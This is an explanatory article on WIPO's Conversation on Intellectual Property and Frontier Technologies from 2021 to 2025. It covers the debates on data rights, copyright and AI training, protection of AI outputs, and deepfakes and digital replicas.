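# The WIPO Conversation from 2021 to 2025: data, generative AI and synthetic media

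## What the WIPO Conversation is and how a session works

The WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies was a series of meetings on how new technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), affects intellectual property. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, held the first in September 2019 and the twelfth in October 2025, and replaced the series with a yearly forum in 2026. WIPO describes the Conversation as an open forum for anyone with a stake in the matter. Government officials, patent examiners, company lawyers, academics, musicians and start-up founders took part. They exchanged views, and their discussions did not bind any government.

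### WIPO and the rights it deals with

WIPO funds itself and has 193 Member States, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Those states make every decision about the organisation's direction and activities through a General Assembly and several committees, as WIPO's *Decision-Making Bodies* describes. The permanent staff, called the Secretariat or the International Bureau, arranges the meetings and writes the documents. The Director General, Daren Tang, heads the Secretariat.

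Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over creations of the mind. WIPO's *Summary of Fourth Session* (2021) records how lawyers at that session of the Conversation defined the main kinds. A patent protects a useful invention. Copyright protects the original expression of an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself or bare facts. Trademarks protect brands. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner has no exclusive right to it, only a remedy against people who obtain, use or disclose it dishonestly. The European Union adds a sui generis ("of its own kind") database right, which protects a substantial investment in a database even if nothing in it is original. Design rights cover the look of a product. All these rights are territorial, so an inventor or artist with customers in ten countries deals with ten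 sets of rules, which is one reason speakers at nearly every session asked for more harmonisation.

### From AI to frontier technologies

The first three sessions, in September 2019 and in July and November 2020, were called the "WIPO Conversation on IP and AI" and were meant to identify the questions that policymakers needed to ask. According to WIPO, their main product was an issues paper by the Secretariat, which drew more than 250 submissions in a public consultation.

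In 2021 WIPO widened the series. The Secretariat explained in its summary of the fourth session that AI remained central but was only one of many technologies changing how people invent, create and do business. Others were robotics, blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections). Together they are called frontier technologies, a term with no agreed definition. WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies*, a web page from the autumn of 2021, applied it to everything from cloud computing to 3D printing and genetic engineering. According to the Secretariat, these technologies all run on data and often produce more of it, so data became the first theme under the wider scope. The series was also renamed, though in 2023 Rodríguez Arguijo's *7th Session of the WIPO Conversation on IP & Frontier Technologies* still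 reminded readers of the old name.

| Session | Date | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 22–23 September 2021 | Data: beyond AI in a fully interconnected world |
| Fifth | 5–6 April 2022 | Frontier technologies in IP administration and registration |
| Sixth | 21–22 September 2022 | AI inventions |
| Seventh | 29–30 March 2023 | IP and the metaverse |
| Eighth | 20–21 September 2023 | Generative AI and IP |
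| Ninth | 13–14 March 2024 | Training the machines: bytes, rights and the copyright conundrum |
| Tenth | 5–6 November 2024 | AI output: to protect, or not to protect |
| Eleventh | 23–24 April 2025 | AI and IP: infrastructure for rights holders and innovation |
| Twelfth | 28–29 October 2025 | Synthetic media |

In practice the wider scope lasted about two years. From the eighth session on, every theme concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The reason was probably public interest, which WIPO's *Generative AI* (2024), a booklet that followed the eighth session, dates to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table differs from WIPO's overview page on the tenth session. The page groups it with the ninth as a session on AI inputs, but the title given in Till (2024), *AI Impacts for IP and Development*, is about outputs.

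### Offices, inventions and virtual worlds

Three sessions took place between the one on data and those on generative AI. The first of these, the fifth session, was about the offices that register patents and trademarks. Six heads of national offices, including those of Australia and Morocco, described how they used or hoped to use AI for searching, translating and sorting applications, and officials from other offices then showed their tools. The British tool, for example, helps inexperienced applicants choose the right categories of goods and warns them of similar trademarks. WIPO's *Summary of the Fifth Session* (2022) also records a warning from Christophe Mazenc, who directed WIPO's global databases, about vendors who promise too much, systems whose quality is hard to measure, and tools that are soon obsolete. Mercy Kainobwisho, Uganda's registrar general, called it wasteful for offices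 to build the same tools separately.

The sixth session tried to clarify the term "AI invention", which people use for at least four things. WIPO's *Summary of the Sixth Session* (2022) distinguishes a new AI model, an invention that contains AI, an invention that a person makes with AI as a tool, and an invention that an AI system makes by itself. Each raises its own legal problem. Michelle Azuaje Pirela of the Universidad Autónoma de Chile said that an algorithm is often abstract mathematics and becomes patentable only as part of a system that solves a technical problem. Nakayama Ichiro of Hokkaido University discussed inventions made with AI as a tool. To be patented, an invention must involve an inventive step, meaning it must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. If the law comes to assume that skilled people use AI, more inventions will count as obvious and patents will be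 harder to get, even for inventors who don't use AI.

The test case for the fourth kind was a pair of patent applications that Stephen Thaler had filed in several countries for inventions that, he said, his AI system DABUS had made autonomously. Many jurisdictions rejected them because their patent law requires a human inventor. Ngozi Aderibigbe, the Nigerian lawyer who moderated the panel, pointed out that applicants who are not allowed to name the machine as the inventor might enter incorrect information on the form, which in some countries is a ground for revoking the patent.

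Avatars of Tang and a colleague opened the seventh session from inside the metaverse, WIPO (2023) reported. The term refers to an immersive, three-dimensional virtual world that works in real time, though it had no agreed definition and some people considered it a new name for video games. WIPO's booklet on the session, *Metaverse* (2023), covers the IP questions for each type of right. Virtual sneakers and handbags had already led to trademark lawsuits. In some countries, designers could not register a virtual object without tying it to a physical one. Because IP rights are territorial and virtual worlds cross borders, platforms had begun to write their own rules for disputes into their terms of service.

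### Two days in Geneva

The Secretariat picked the theme and drew up the programme. At the end of the fourth session, Ken-Ichiro Natsume, an Assistant Director General, suggested two topics for 2022: technology inside IP offices and a practical look at AI inventions. These became the topics of the fifth and sixth sessions.

WIPO's *Program* (2023) outlines the seventh session. After a ten-minute opening, the audience answered an online poll ("Have you been in the Metaverse?"). Six experts and a moderator then discussed what the metaverse was for 75 minutes and took questions for another 15. Developers and business people described their work next, and IP specialists made up the last panel of the day. The second morning covered video games and the enforcement of rights.

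Governments did not speak until the middle of the second afternoon. The programme lists nineteen presenters from states and IP offices in a slot of an hour and three quarters, or about five and a half minutes each. Everyone else shared half an hour, in which nine people spoke, including representatives of the record industry's international federation, a Spanish performers' society and Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. Closing remarks took the final fifteen minutes.

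Other sessions varied the format. The eighth began with a keynote by the psychologist Gary Marcus, according to WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2023), and the tenth with a quiz called "Copyrightable or not?", which WIPO's *Program* (2024) lists after the opening speeches. Speakers from the floor had more time at the sixth, where WIPO's *Program* (2022) sets aside an hour for seven speakers, and at the fourth, where about 25 people spoke. Still, experts invited by the Secretariat spoke for most of the time. A count of who said what at a session therefore reflects the Secretariat's choices at least as much as the balance of opinion worldwide.

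Natsume, a WIPO official, closed the fourth session with two takeaways of his own, announced webinars on national data policies and promised updates to an online collection of national strategies. Sessions produced little formal outcome beyond closing remarks and announcements like these.

### Why it was not a committee

In WIPO's standing committees, by contrast, states put forward proposals, often through regional groups, and argue over them. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 45 Blog Day 4 Judgment Day* describes one such argument in the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR), where delegates were divided over how far to support a proposal by the Latin American and Caribbean group. Group B, which consists of industrialised countries, pointed to the time that existing agenda items needed. The United States wanted the committee to concentrate on getting more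 countries to join the existing copyright treaties.

WIPO committees can end up negotiating even a list of speakers. *WIPO Committee on Development Has to Settle Again for Meagre Results* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014) reports that developing countries in WIPO's development committee did not accept the speakers the Secretariat had proposed for a conference on IP and development. A Latin American compromise also failed, and the committee postponed the question to its next session. Ten years later, the SCCR asked for an information session on generative AI, an event that looks much like a day of the Conversation. The SCCR's instructions, which Till reproduces, required the Secretariat to consult Member States on the programme and send a draft to the regional groups at least two months ahead.

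The Conversation negotiated nothing and adopted no texts, which is probably why it could move fast enough to take up generative AI ten months after ChatGPT appeared. But even a good proposal from the floor went no further unless a state took it to a committee or the Secretariat chose to act on it. A delegate's statement at a session is evidence of what a government was thinking or doing at that moment, not of its negotiating position.

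### What the sessions left behind

The available documents vary by session. WIPO published programmes, speakers' slides and video recordings, and for some sessions also profiles of the speakers, such as WIPO's *Speakers Profiles* (2023) for the eighth. For the second and third sessions, it also put almost 100 written statements into a searchable database with links to the video. The programmes don't prove who attended. WIPO's *Provisional Program* (2025) for the eleventh session, for example, is dated the day before the opening, so it shows only whom the organisers expected.

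The most useful documents are the Secretariat's full summaries of the fourth, fifth and sixth sessions, which run to a dozen pages or more and go through the panels speaker by speaker. In July 2026, more than three years after the seventh session, WIPO was still promising a summary of it "soon" in *Metaverse and IP*, and it does not seem to have published a full summary of any later session. For the seventh and eighth sessions, WIPO issued short illustrated booklets for policymakers and businesses. It also published a booklet, *AI Inventions* (2023), on the sixth session's theme.

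This difference affects whether readers can tell who argued what. The sixth session's summary records that Caroline Jacobson of Ericsson proposed treating AI-generated inventions like other computer-implemented ones, and that Corey Salsberg of the drug company Novartis worried about who counts as the inventor. The booklet on generative AI contrasts the views of "developers" and "copyright owners" without names, replies or any indication of how many people in the room held either view. Even the full summaries become vague when they reach the open discussion, and the fourth session's often refers only to "one speaker" or "a counterpoint". For the later sessions, readers have only many hours of video and reports by outsiders, such as Polo-Jansen's *The 9th WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies*.

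### How many people came

WIPO's attendance figures do not all measure the same thing. For the fourth session, which took place entirely online, the summary gives over 1,300 attendees from 110 countries, while the news item by WIPO (2021) gives over 1,000 people from 113 countries "tuning in live". Both totals could be right if some people watched later, but a live audience cannot come from more countries than the whole audience. WIPO must have counted in two ways or corrected its figures between the two publications.

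The fifth session, also online, had over 900 attendees from 117 countries. The sixth, the first of these that people could also attend in person, had 772 from over 107. The figure for the metaverse session, more than 3,700 people from 144 countries, counts registrants, and many people who sign up for a free online event never attend. In its news item on the session, WIPO wrote only that it "drew interest from" over 3,000 people in 140 countries. For the eighth session WIPO (2023) reported more than 2,000 people from 160 countries, and for the tenth Till gives 1,500 attendees. Leaving out the registrants, the audience shrank over the first three of these sessions and grew once generative AI became the subject, which is plausible.

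Till's slides of December 2024 give a total of 12,000 participants from 172 countries after ten sessions. Shortly before the twelfth session, WIPO's overview page gave almost 14,000 from the same 172 countries. The published figures for six of the first ten sessions already add up to about 10,200, including registrants. The totals are therefore probably sums of session figures, which count anyone who attended several sessions once for each.

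## Data and the training of AI systems

The fourth session, held online on 22 and 23 September 2021, covered the value of data, who may control it and whether existing IP rights are enough. By the eighth session, in September 2023, and the ninth, in March 2024, the debate had narrowed to the training of generative AI on copyrighted works.

### What data is worth

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, spoke on the opening panel. According to WIPO's summary, she argued that data creates value when someone uses it to do something different from, and better than, what they would have done without it. Some of that value is financial, and some is social and hard to measure. Dean Jolliffe of the World Bank, who moderated, gave an example of social value, which Nurton (2022) retells in *Data*, an article for WIPO's magazine. A cyclone killed nearly 10,000 people in the Indian state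 of Odisha in 1999. The state then combined its scattered weather data in one system, and when a storm of similar size came in 2013, the authorities evacuated more than a million people in time.

In *Data*, the slides for her talk, Coyle (2021) called market solutions for data inefficient by themselves, because the private value of data differs from its social value and some good uses, such as evacuation, earn no money. She also called data relational, and told the session that her own temperature is useful only to someone who knows the average for the population. If each person decides alone what happens to their data, uses that would help everyone may never come about. She thought governments might have to step in, for example where the public bodies that could use data on traffic or air quality have no budget for it.

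Jiro Kokuryo of Keio University doubted that markets built for goods that cannot be shared would suit data, because many people can use the same data without using it up. He proposed something closer to a potluck dinner, where everyone contributes and benefits, with data stewards who owe loyalty to the people the data describes. Kung-Chung Liu of Singapore Management University wanted regulation to favour open access to big data, both in general and sector by sector, because he considered competition law too slow.

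Companies that gather data saw it differently. Lucie Arntz works for Aspheris, which trains algorithms on each dataset where its owner keeps it and combines the results into one model. She said the law took little account of how hard it is to build up a store of data, or how valuable it is. This is the usual argument for a property right in data, and the second day's legal panel went through the rights that might apply.

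### What each right protects

Copyright covers very little data, because a single data point is a fact, as Bret Hrivnak of the International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property explained. A database can be protected if someone chose or arranged its contents creatively. An anthology editor is more likely to meet this test than an operator of ten thousand sensors who records everything and arranges it by date.

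The panel did not fully agree on how far patents protect data. Igor Drozdov, the moderator, thought patent law came closest to protecting raw data, because a patent covers the collection of information needed to reach a certain result. Hrivnak said patents protect ways of creating and using data but never the data itself. In his view, a competitor who arrives at the same figures by another method would not infringe the patent. Taiwo Oriola similarly said that technical information is patentable only if it amounts to an invention.

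Trade secrets offer the broadest protection. Elisabeth Kasznar Fekete, a Brazilian lawyer, said they can protect the data itself as well as the contents and configuration of a database. But they are not exclusive rights, and the confidentiality agreements that companies add to them bind only those who sign. A speaker from the floor pointed out that if a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot check the system for bias, which may deny a defendant due process when a court relies on the system in a criminal case.

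The European database right is the only one of the four that rewards investment itself. Tatiana Eleni Synodinou of the University of Cyprus said that academics had argued about it since the EU adopted it in 1996, and that some feared it would let companies appropriate information.

Drozdov asked the panel whether the system as a whole struck the right balance. Hrivnak wanted more flexible protection that recognised developers' investment. Kasznar Fekete thought existing law could adapt and preferred to speed up licensing, for instance with standard royalty-free licences. Carlo Scollo Lavizzari, who practises in Basel, urged extreme care in creating new IP rights and in exempting whole technologies from existing ones. Synodinou asked for more empirical research before anyone extended the database right.

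### A database made by AI

Her own example shows why extending the right would be difficult. In it, a company spends millions on an AI system that reads satellite images of farmland and records the crop in every field. The resulting table has no human author and contains nothing original. Those facts would defeat a copyright claim but not a claim to the database right, which depends on investment.

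In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice limited the kind of investment that counts towards the database right. The British Horseracing Board, which drew up the lists of runners for British races, had sued the bookmaker William Hill for using its data. The court held that money spent on obtaining existing data counts, but money spent on creating new data does not. The board had created the lists itself, so its spending on them did not count.

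The crop-mapping company could be said either to have obtained its data or to have created it. The wheat was in the field before the AI processed the picture, but no record of it existed until the software classified the image. Synodinou set out both views in general terms. AI can be seen as discovering patterns already present in data or as producing new information, and she thought it unclear which view would prevail. Even if the first did, the company would still have to show that running an AI system was a substantial investment in the database. If the system had instead invented a million imaginary farms for testing software, the cost of inventing them would not count under the 2004 ruling.

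### Mining text and data

After discussing the data that AI produces, Scollo Lavizzari addressed the data it needs. Text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data, usually involves copying them. He said that American and European law both start from the rule that copying for TDM infringes copyright unless the miner has a licence or an exception applies.

Copyright exceptions for text and data mining differ between jurisdictions. In the United States, miners have to rely on fair use, a general defence. Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two specific exceptions. Article 3 allows mining for scientific research, and Article 4 allows anyone to mine, even for profit, unless the rights holder has reserved the right (known as opting out). Japan has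 a broad exception intended to promote AI, as Nurton noted. Scollo Lavizzari considered these differences an obstacle to AI, but he also wanted publishers to have a reason to keep supplying good material.

### The argument from the floor in 2021

Several speakers from the floor cited Japan as an example to follow. Japan had considered a new exclusive right in data, under which anyone using the data would need permission, but rejected it as too restrictive for innovation. Instead, in 2018 it added a rule on "Shared Data with Limited Access" to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act. A business can now claim damages or an injunction if someone uses such data without authorisation, even if the data does not qualify as a trade secret. Japan wanted to give businesses a remedy against malicious acts but otherwise leave data as free to use as possible.

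South Korea had watched Japan closely and proposed legislation of its own. Its main concern was that developers might infringe copyright by extracting data through text and data mining and training algorithms on it. "Data ownership" also lacked a clear definition and did not fit the civil law concept of ownership, so South Korea wanted to consider protecting data but to be very cautious about ownership rights. One objection was that Korean law already protected data too tightly and that the amendments would slow innovation. Advocates of stronger copyright complained that recent changes in both Japan and Korea favoured AI over creators. The two sides may have had different provisions in mind.

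Speakers already disagreed about whether training AI on artistic works is infringement, a dispute that continued in later sessions. One called it clear infringement and considered anything the system then produced an adaptation of those works. This speaker also argued that if a developer trained an algorithm under the EU's research exception and later sold it, the exemption should lapse retroactively. Another saw no infringement, because mining yields information that was not explicitly present in any of the works. A third noted that IP law has always left ideas and information free, as the building blocks of new work, and advised caution about adding another right.

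Others wanted the law to specify who owns data, mostly for practical reasons. When one company processes another's data, unclear ownership makes liability unclear too. When two companies merge their datasets, it may be unclear who owns the result. Contracts can settle this for the companies that sign them, but the terms differ from contract to contract and usually stay confidential. Opponents replied that nobody can or should own raw data. Because many people can use it at once, they argued, the law should not create a property right in it and should only define "raw data" so that contracts can use the term.

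This reply led to the session's most ambitious proposal, that WIPO should mediate access to data that companies need to compete. Competition law usually applies only when a company dominates its market, but WIPO's mediation would have covered other cases too. The summary cites a 2020 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice as a precedent, but a mediator, unlike a court, needs both sides to agree. The summary does not explain why a company with valuable data would take part.

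One speaker proposed a WIPO working group to prepare data that patent offices never publish, such as data on refused applications, for shared use. Another suggested a new legal category called "life data" for everything a person leaves behind online and offline, which people could treat as their property. A third proposal was to study how businesses could share unstructured data without losing their rights in it.

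Speakers also warned of "data colonialism", in which poorer countries supply data while the profits mostly go to highly industrialised ones. They asked that the poorer countries receive affordable licences and technology in return. Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri of Strathmore University in Kenya had said on the first day that developing countries had often copied Europe's privacy rules although their circumstances were quite different. In some of them, she said, religious institutions and aid agencies hold large stores of data that local law does not fully govern.

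### The eighth session and the turn to generative AI

Two years later the psychologist Gary Marcus opened the eighth session. In remarks that WIPO quoted, he said the world must not leave AI unregulated but must also avoid "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. The WIPO programme listed Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on the panel about regulation that followed.

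The next panel, on uses of AI, included the choreographer Louise Crnkovic-Friis, Chris Horton of Universal Music and the founders of Sign-Speak, a start-up whose software recognises sign language. WIPO's booklet on generative AI lists the IP problems raised by such cases, most of which involve training data. Small firms worried about complying with IP rules while large competitors could take legal risks. In fashion and television, a narrow training set could lead to the misuse of traditional cultural expressions. A supplier of stock images noted that visual data is often under copyright, so anyone who trains on it needs permission.

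Péter Mezei, a Hungarian law professor, moderated the panel on access to training data, with lawyers from Sweden, Australia, Uruguay, Malaysia and the United States. Infojustice, a website on copyright and user rights, reported on the part about Latin America, which the Uruguayan lawyer Matías Jackson Bertón probably presented. Copyright exceptions in the region covered quotation and traditional teaching but not text and data mining. Of nineteen countries, eight had an AI strategy, five of those mentioned IP, and only Brazil was dealing with copyright. Infojustice concluded that Latin America needed broader exceptions and more uniform laws. Its argument concerns research uses, a narrower case than commercial training.

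The second day's programme listed Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes an image generator, on the same panel as Paul Reinitz of the photo agency Getty. Getty was then suing Stability AI over the use of its pictures.

### How training uses a work

A language model is a network of simple units, arranged in layers, with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. To train it, developers first collect text, often by copying it from the internet. The model predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect patterns across the whole collection. According to WIPO's booklet, developers trained the original GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, on 570 gigabytes of text.

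Polo-Jansen reported that Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the ninth session that a model trained on a small or poor dataset makes poor predictions. Copyrighted works are especially useful for training because they are the kind of material people recognise and enjoy, and generative AI would be much less capable without them. Developers can therefore argue that they need these works, and creators can reply that works so necessary must be worth paying for.

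### The case for exceptions or fair use

According to the booklet, developers say that a model keeps no permanent copy of any work, only weights, and so learns much as a person does from reading books or looking at pictures. They conclude that existing exceptions cover training. They add that large training sets reflect humanity better and reduce bias, and that AI gives creators a new tool without replacing them.

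The point about permanent copies is weaker than it looks, because a developer who downloads a million books to train a model has copied them, even if it deletes them afterwards. If Scollo Lavizzari was right about American and European law, that first copy already needs a licence or an exception. The comparison with a human reader cannot show that no copying took place, but it may help to show that an exception ought to apply, since nobody needs a licence to learn from a book.

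The ninth session devoted a conversation to how far machines and brains learn alike. WIPO's programme planned for a neuroscientist and a computer scientist to discuss the question. In a speech that appears in the European Writers' Council's *EWC joined the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Frontier Technologies* (2024), Nicole Pfister Fetz, the council's secretary general, rejected the vocabulary. She said that words like "training" and "learning" humanise a mathematical process, and that books are not "data".

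Creative Commons (2023) made a different argument against relying on copyright, saying that it is neither a social safety net nor an ethical framework, although regulation of generative AI has to take social and ethical concerns into account. On this view, an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has a real problem, but copyright may be the wrong tool for it. The organisation also mentioned an open letter to the US Congress from more than 180 artists who use generative AI and wanted a say, so creators were not all on one side.

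### The case for consent and payment

The International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), whose 225 member societies represent more than five million creators, spoke for the other side at both sessions. CISAC (2023) argued that because a model's value depends on the works used to train it, developers have reason to take as many works as they can, often without regard for rights. In its view, the model's products then compete with the people whose works trained it. CISAC therefore wanted creators to be free to license their works for training or to refuse, and it opposed broad new exceptions. It also offered its members' services in arranging the licences, which gives it an interest in the outcome.

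Six months later, CISAC (2024) made more specific demands. It wanted developers to obtain licences, pay fairly and keep detailed records of the works they use, because authors cannot enforce their rights if they cannot find out whether a model was trained on their songs. It also asked lawmakers not to extend TDM exceptions that lack an opt-out to commercial training. CISAC argued that doing so could violate the three-step test in the international copyright treaties, which limits exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Training without payment arguably conflicts with normal exploitation if a licensing market for training data exists, but this argument is much weaker if no such market could work.

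Pfister Fetz said companies should have to ask authors first, because an opt-out leaves authors with the work and cost of protecting themselves. She denied that text and data mining (TDM) exceptions cover generative AI. But she wanted no new treaty, because she thought existing copyright law was adequate and only its enforcement was weak.

The ninth session's first panel brought the two sides together. According to WIPO's speaker profiles, Joseph Gratz was defending OpenAI and Stability AI in all their pending American copyright cases, and Geoff Taylor was in charge of AI at Sony Music. They were to appear with Tinodiwa Zambe Makoni, a comics artist from Zimbabwe, and Emily Jones, who studies trade policy at Oxford. WIPO (2024) reported that Daren Tang, its Director General, had just told the audience that fax machines, video recorders and the internet had also disrupted the IP system, which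 had adapted each time. This is true, but adapting took years of lawsuits in several of those cases. The programme also included a panel on litigation.

### How much, and who decides

Polo-Jansen reports two possible measures of fair payment from the discussion: how much of a creator's work a developer uses, and how much revenue the model earns. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Yecid Rios, a Colombian lawyer, favoured payment in proportion to use.

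Proportional shares can be tiny. A novel of 100,000 words is a little over half a megabyte, about a millionth of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. If developers paid by volume, its author would receive roughly one dollar out of every million. A good novel may contribute more to a model than the same volume of web pages, but WIPO's booklet says there is no easy way to measure a single work's contribution. Under collective licences, developers avoid this measurement by paying a lump sum for a whole repertoire, which the collecting societies then have to decide how to divide.

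Nicola Lucchi of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona pointed out that the European opt-out protects creators better than American law but could leave European developers with less training data than their American competitors. If a country protects its authors, developers may just train their systems elsewhere, which gives governments a reason to wait for one another to act. But according to the International Publishers Association, the South African publisher Brian Wafawarowa warned at the 48th session of WIPO's copyright committee, the SCCR, that an exception for training could destroy his company's business.

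In late 2026 the courts are still working out the law on training. The same SCCR session heard about a growing number of cases in India, China, the United States and Europe. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though the judge in the Meta case said that training on copyrighted works without permission will often be illegal. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware had rejected the defence for ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court noted that the tool was not generative AI.

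## AI outputs, digital replicas and deepfakes

The tenth session, on 5 and 6 November 2024, moved from the inputs of AI models to their outputs. *AI Output*, a notice of the event from the Copyright Alliance, an American association, lists three questions: whether copyright should protect AI outputs, whether outputs infringe the works used in training, and how IP should respond to deepfakes and digital replicas. A deepfake is a realistic but false depiction of someone saying or doing something. A digital replica is any realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance, made with or without that person's consent. The twelfth session, on 28 and 29 October 2025, dealt mainly with deepfakes and digital replicas.

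### Whether AI output needs protection

WIPO scheduled its chief economist, Carsten Fink, to give the first talk of the tenth session, on reasons for limiting IP protection to human work. In a paper on the subject written earlier that year, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024) argue that whether a person or a machine made an invention matters less to an economist than whether innovation still needs costly investment, and so an incentive.

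In one thought experiment, AI replaces human inventors completely and the law refuses patents for its inventions. If innovation consisted only of inventing, society would lose nothing from the lack of patents, because inventions would be free. But a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, which often fail, and a company has little reason to pay for them if competitors can then copy the drug.

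Applied to copyright, this test gives mixed results. Someone who can generate an illustration in seconds for a few cents hardly needs an exclusive right as an incentive, but a feature film made with AI may still cost millions to finish and market. The economic case for protection therefore depends on what a work costs rather than on who made it, which is the criterion in copyright law.

CISAC (2024), the confederation of authors' societies, views copyright as a reward for human creative effort. It asked governments to watch the international consensus before extending copyright or similar protection to AI outputs. Otherwise, an AI-generated song might have an owner in one country but not in another, which would disrupt trade.

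### How much a person has to contribute

Most people who use AI do some of the work themselves, and courts disagree about how much is enough for copyright. The panel on this question was to include Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, and Zhu Ge of the Beijing Internet Court, who, according to WIPO's speaker profiles, had presided over a case about AI-generated images. In that case, *Li v. Liu*, a man generated a picture of a young woman using Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used it without permission. The court ruled in November 2023 that the man's choice of prompts and settings reflected his own intellectual effort, so he owned the copyright.

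The US Copyright Office took a stricter view of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that Jason Allen made with the generator Midjourney. The image had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and Allen said he had revised his prompt more than 600 times. The office still refused to register it because he would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated.

At the twelfth session, *Catalyzing Growth and Development*, by the Nigerian law lecturer Ohiro (2025), compared the main approaches to authorship of AI outputs. The United States requires a human author and has rejected Stephen Thaler's claim for a work that his AI system made autonomously. China takes a pragmatic approach. Britain treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a work as its author, but that could be either the user who typed the prompt or the company that built the model.

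CISAC doubted that any threshold would work for long. If the law protects "AI-assisted" works but not "AI-generated" ones, a user can generate a song, change a few notes and declare it AI-assisted. A broadcaster playing an excerpt might also have to report exactly which part a human wrote. These difficulties are real, but they also make CISAC's first demand hard to meet, because a law that rewards only human effort has to separate it from the machine's contribution somehow.

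WIPO's Ken-Ichiro Natsume said at a panel in February 2026 that existing copyright systems could cope with AI-generated content, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI and the Creative Economy* (2026).

### When an output infringes

An AI-generated picture can infringe copyright if it reproduces enough of a protected one. Lo Khai Yi, a Malaysian lawyer, was to speak about the "Mickey Mouse" problem. Researchers had found that a short, simple prompt can produce an almost exact copy of a famous character. The usual explanation is memorisation, in which a model trained on thousands of images of the same mouse encodes it in detail in its weights. The model may then produce that mouse when someone asks only for a cartoon mouse. In many countries a person can infringe copyright without meaning to, so a user who publishes the picture may be liable. CISAC pointed out that users cannot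 find out which works a developer used, so they are badly placed to judge the risk.

Most outputs do not closely resemble any single work. A panel called "Pay per use?" was to consider whether anyone could or should link an output to the artists whose work developers had scraped. *The 10th WIPO conversation on intellectual property (IP) and frontier technologies*, a research paper about the session, presents pay-per-use models for training data as a way to pay creators fairly. These models also depend on measuring what each work contributes.

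Artists whose style a model imitates have a weaker claim. At the twelfth session, the Belgian lawyer Benoit Van Asbroeck explained in *IP & Synthetic Media* (2025) that EU copyright protects only objectively identifiable expression. A picture that imitates a living painter's style but has a new subject and composition normally does not infringe copyright.

WIPO scheduled forty minutes on deepfakes at the end of the first day of the tenth session, when the Indian lawyer Madhu Gadodia was due to discuss prominent cases and how copyright could adapt. A year later, WIPO devoted two days to the subject.

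### What synthetic media is good and bad for

Synthetic media means images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered, for honest or deceptive purposes. WIPO reported that more than 1,700 people took part in the twelfth session. Anderson Rocha, who teaches AI and digital forensics at the University of Campinas in Brazil, gave the session's technical presentation on how people produce synthetic media and whether it can be detected. In slides for a workshop on deepfakes the same year, Rocha (2025) attributed the rise of synthetic media to unprecedented amounts of data, more processing power and better AI.

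Other slides in Rocha's *Synthetic Realities* (2024) help explain why detection has become harder. Forgers used to copy one part of a photograph and paste it over another, for example to cover a person with grass. Software could look for the matching patches, although compression, rotation and changes in scale or lighting made them harder to find. A fully generated picture contains no pasted patch, so a detector must look for subtler traces, which may differ between generators.

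Wolfram Weimer, Germany's culture minister, then gave a short keynote through a lifelike avatar, a digital replica that he had approved. He said that AI should "serve people, not replace them".

The next panel included companies that sell such products. According to WIPO's profiles, Michael Jung's company, DeepBrain AI, supplies artificial newsreaders to Korean broadcasters, and Rayan Sadri's Carez AI makes synthetic medical images for research. Panellists also mentioned cheaper film production, translation into many languages and bringing historical archives to life. Ohiro added that trainee surgeons can practise on simulations, and that synthetic patient records can train diagnostic systems while protecting all patients' privacy. The privacy claim is too strong, because a model can memorise the patient records it was trained on, just as it can memorise cartoon characters.

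Panellists listed harms including identity theft, manipulated evidence and online abuse. In *“Deepfakes”, “digital replicas” and performers’ rights*, Mathilde Pavis noted that the early victims were mostly women and minors, shown in sexual content made without their consent. Ohiro described a 2024 fraud in which a deepfake video call tricked an employee into transferring $25 million. She also cited Gabon, where the president fell ill in 2018. Opponents suspected that a video of him was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup days after its release. Nobody has shown that the video was fake. Ohiro said that in developing countries the possibility of a deepfake can do as much damage as a real one.

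### A cloned voice and the law outside IP

Suppose a producer collects a singer's albums, trains a voice model on them and releases a new song, with his own words and melody, in what sounds like her voice. A drinks company then uses the song in an advertisement. The singer did not agree to any of this.

Caroline Ncube of the University of Cape Town chaired the panel on the law outside IP. Its speakers came from Italy, the United States, China, Britain and Uruguay. They described civil, administrative and criminal remedies (Musiza 2025, *Event Report*).

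In much of continental Europe, the singer could rely on personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and identity. Catallozzi, a judge at Italy's Supreme Court, includes the voice in what these rights cover in *Personality Rights* (2025). Courts balance the rights against freedom of expression, partly by asking whether a publication contributes to a debate of general interest. They protect people more strongly against false statements and unauthorised commercial use, so the singer would have a better chance against the advertisement than against the song. Catallozzi also warned that traditional claims are hard to apply to synthetic media, which often contains no actual image of the person. A cloned voice raises the same difficulty because it is not a recording of the singer.

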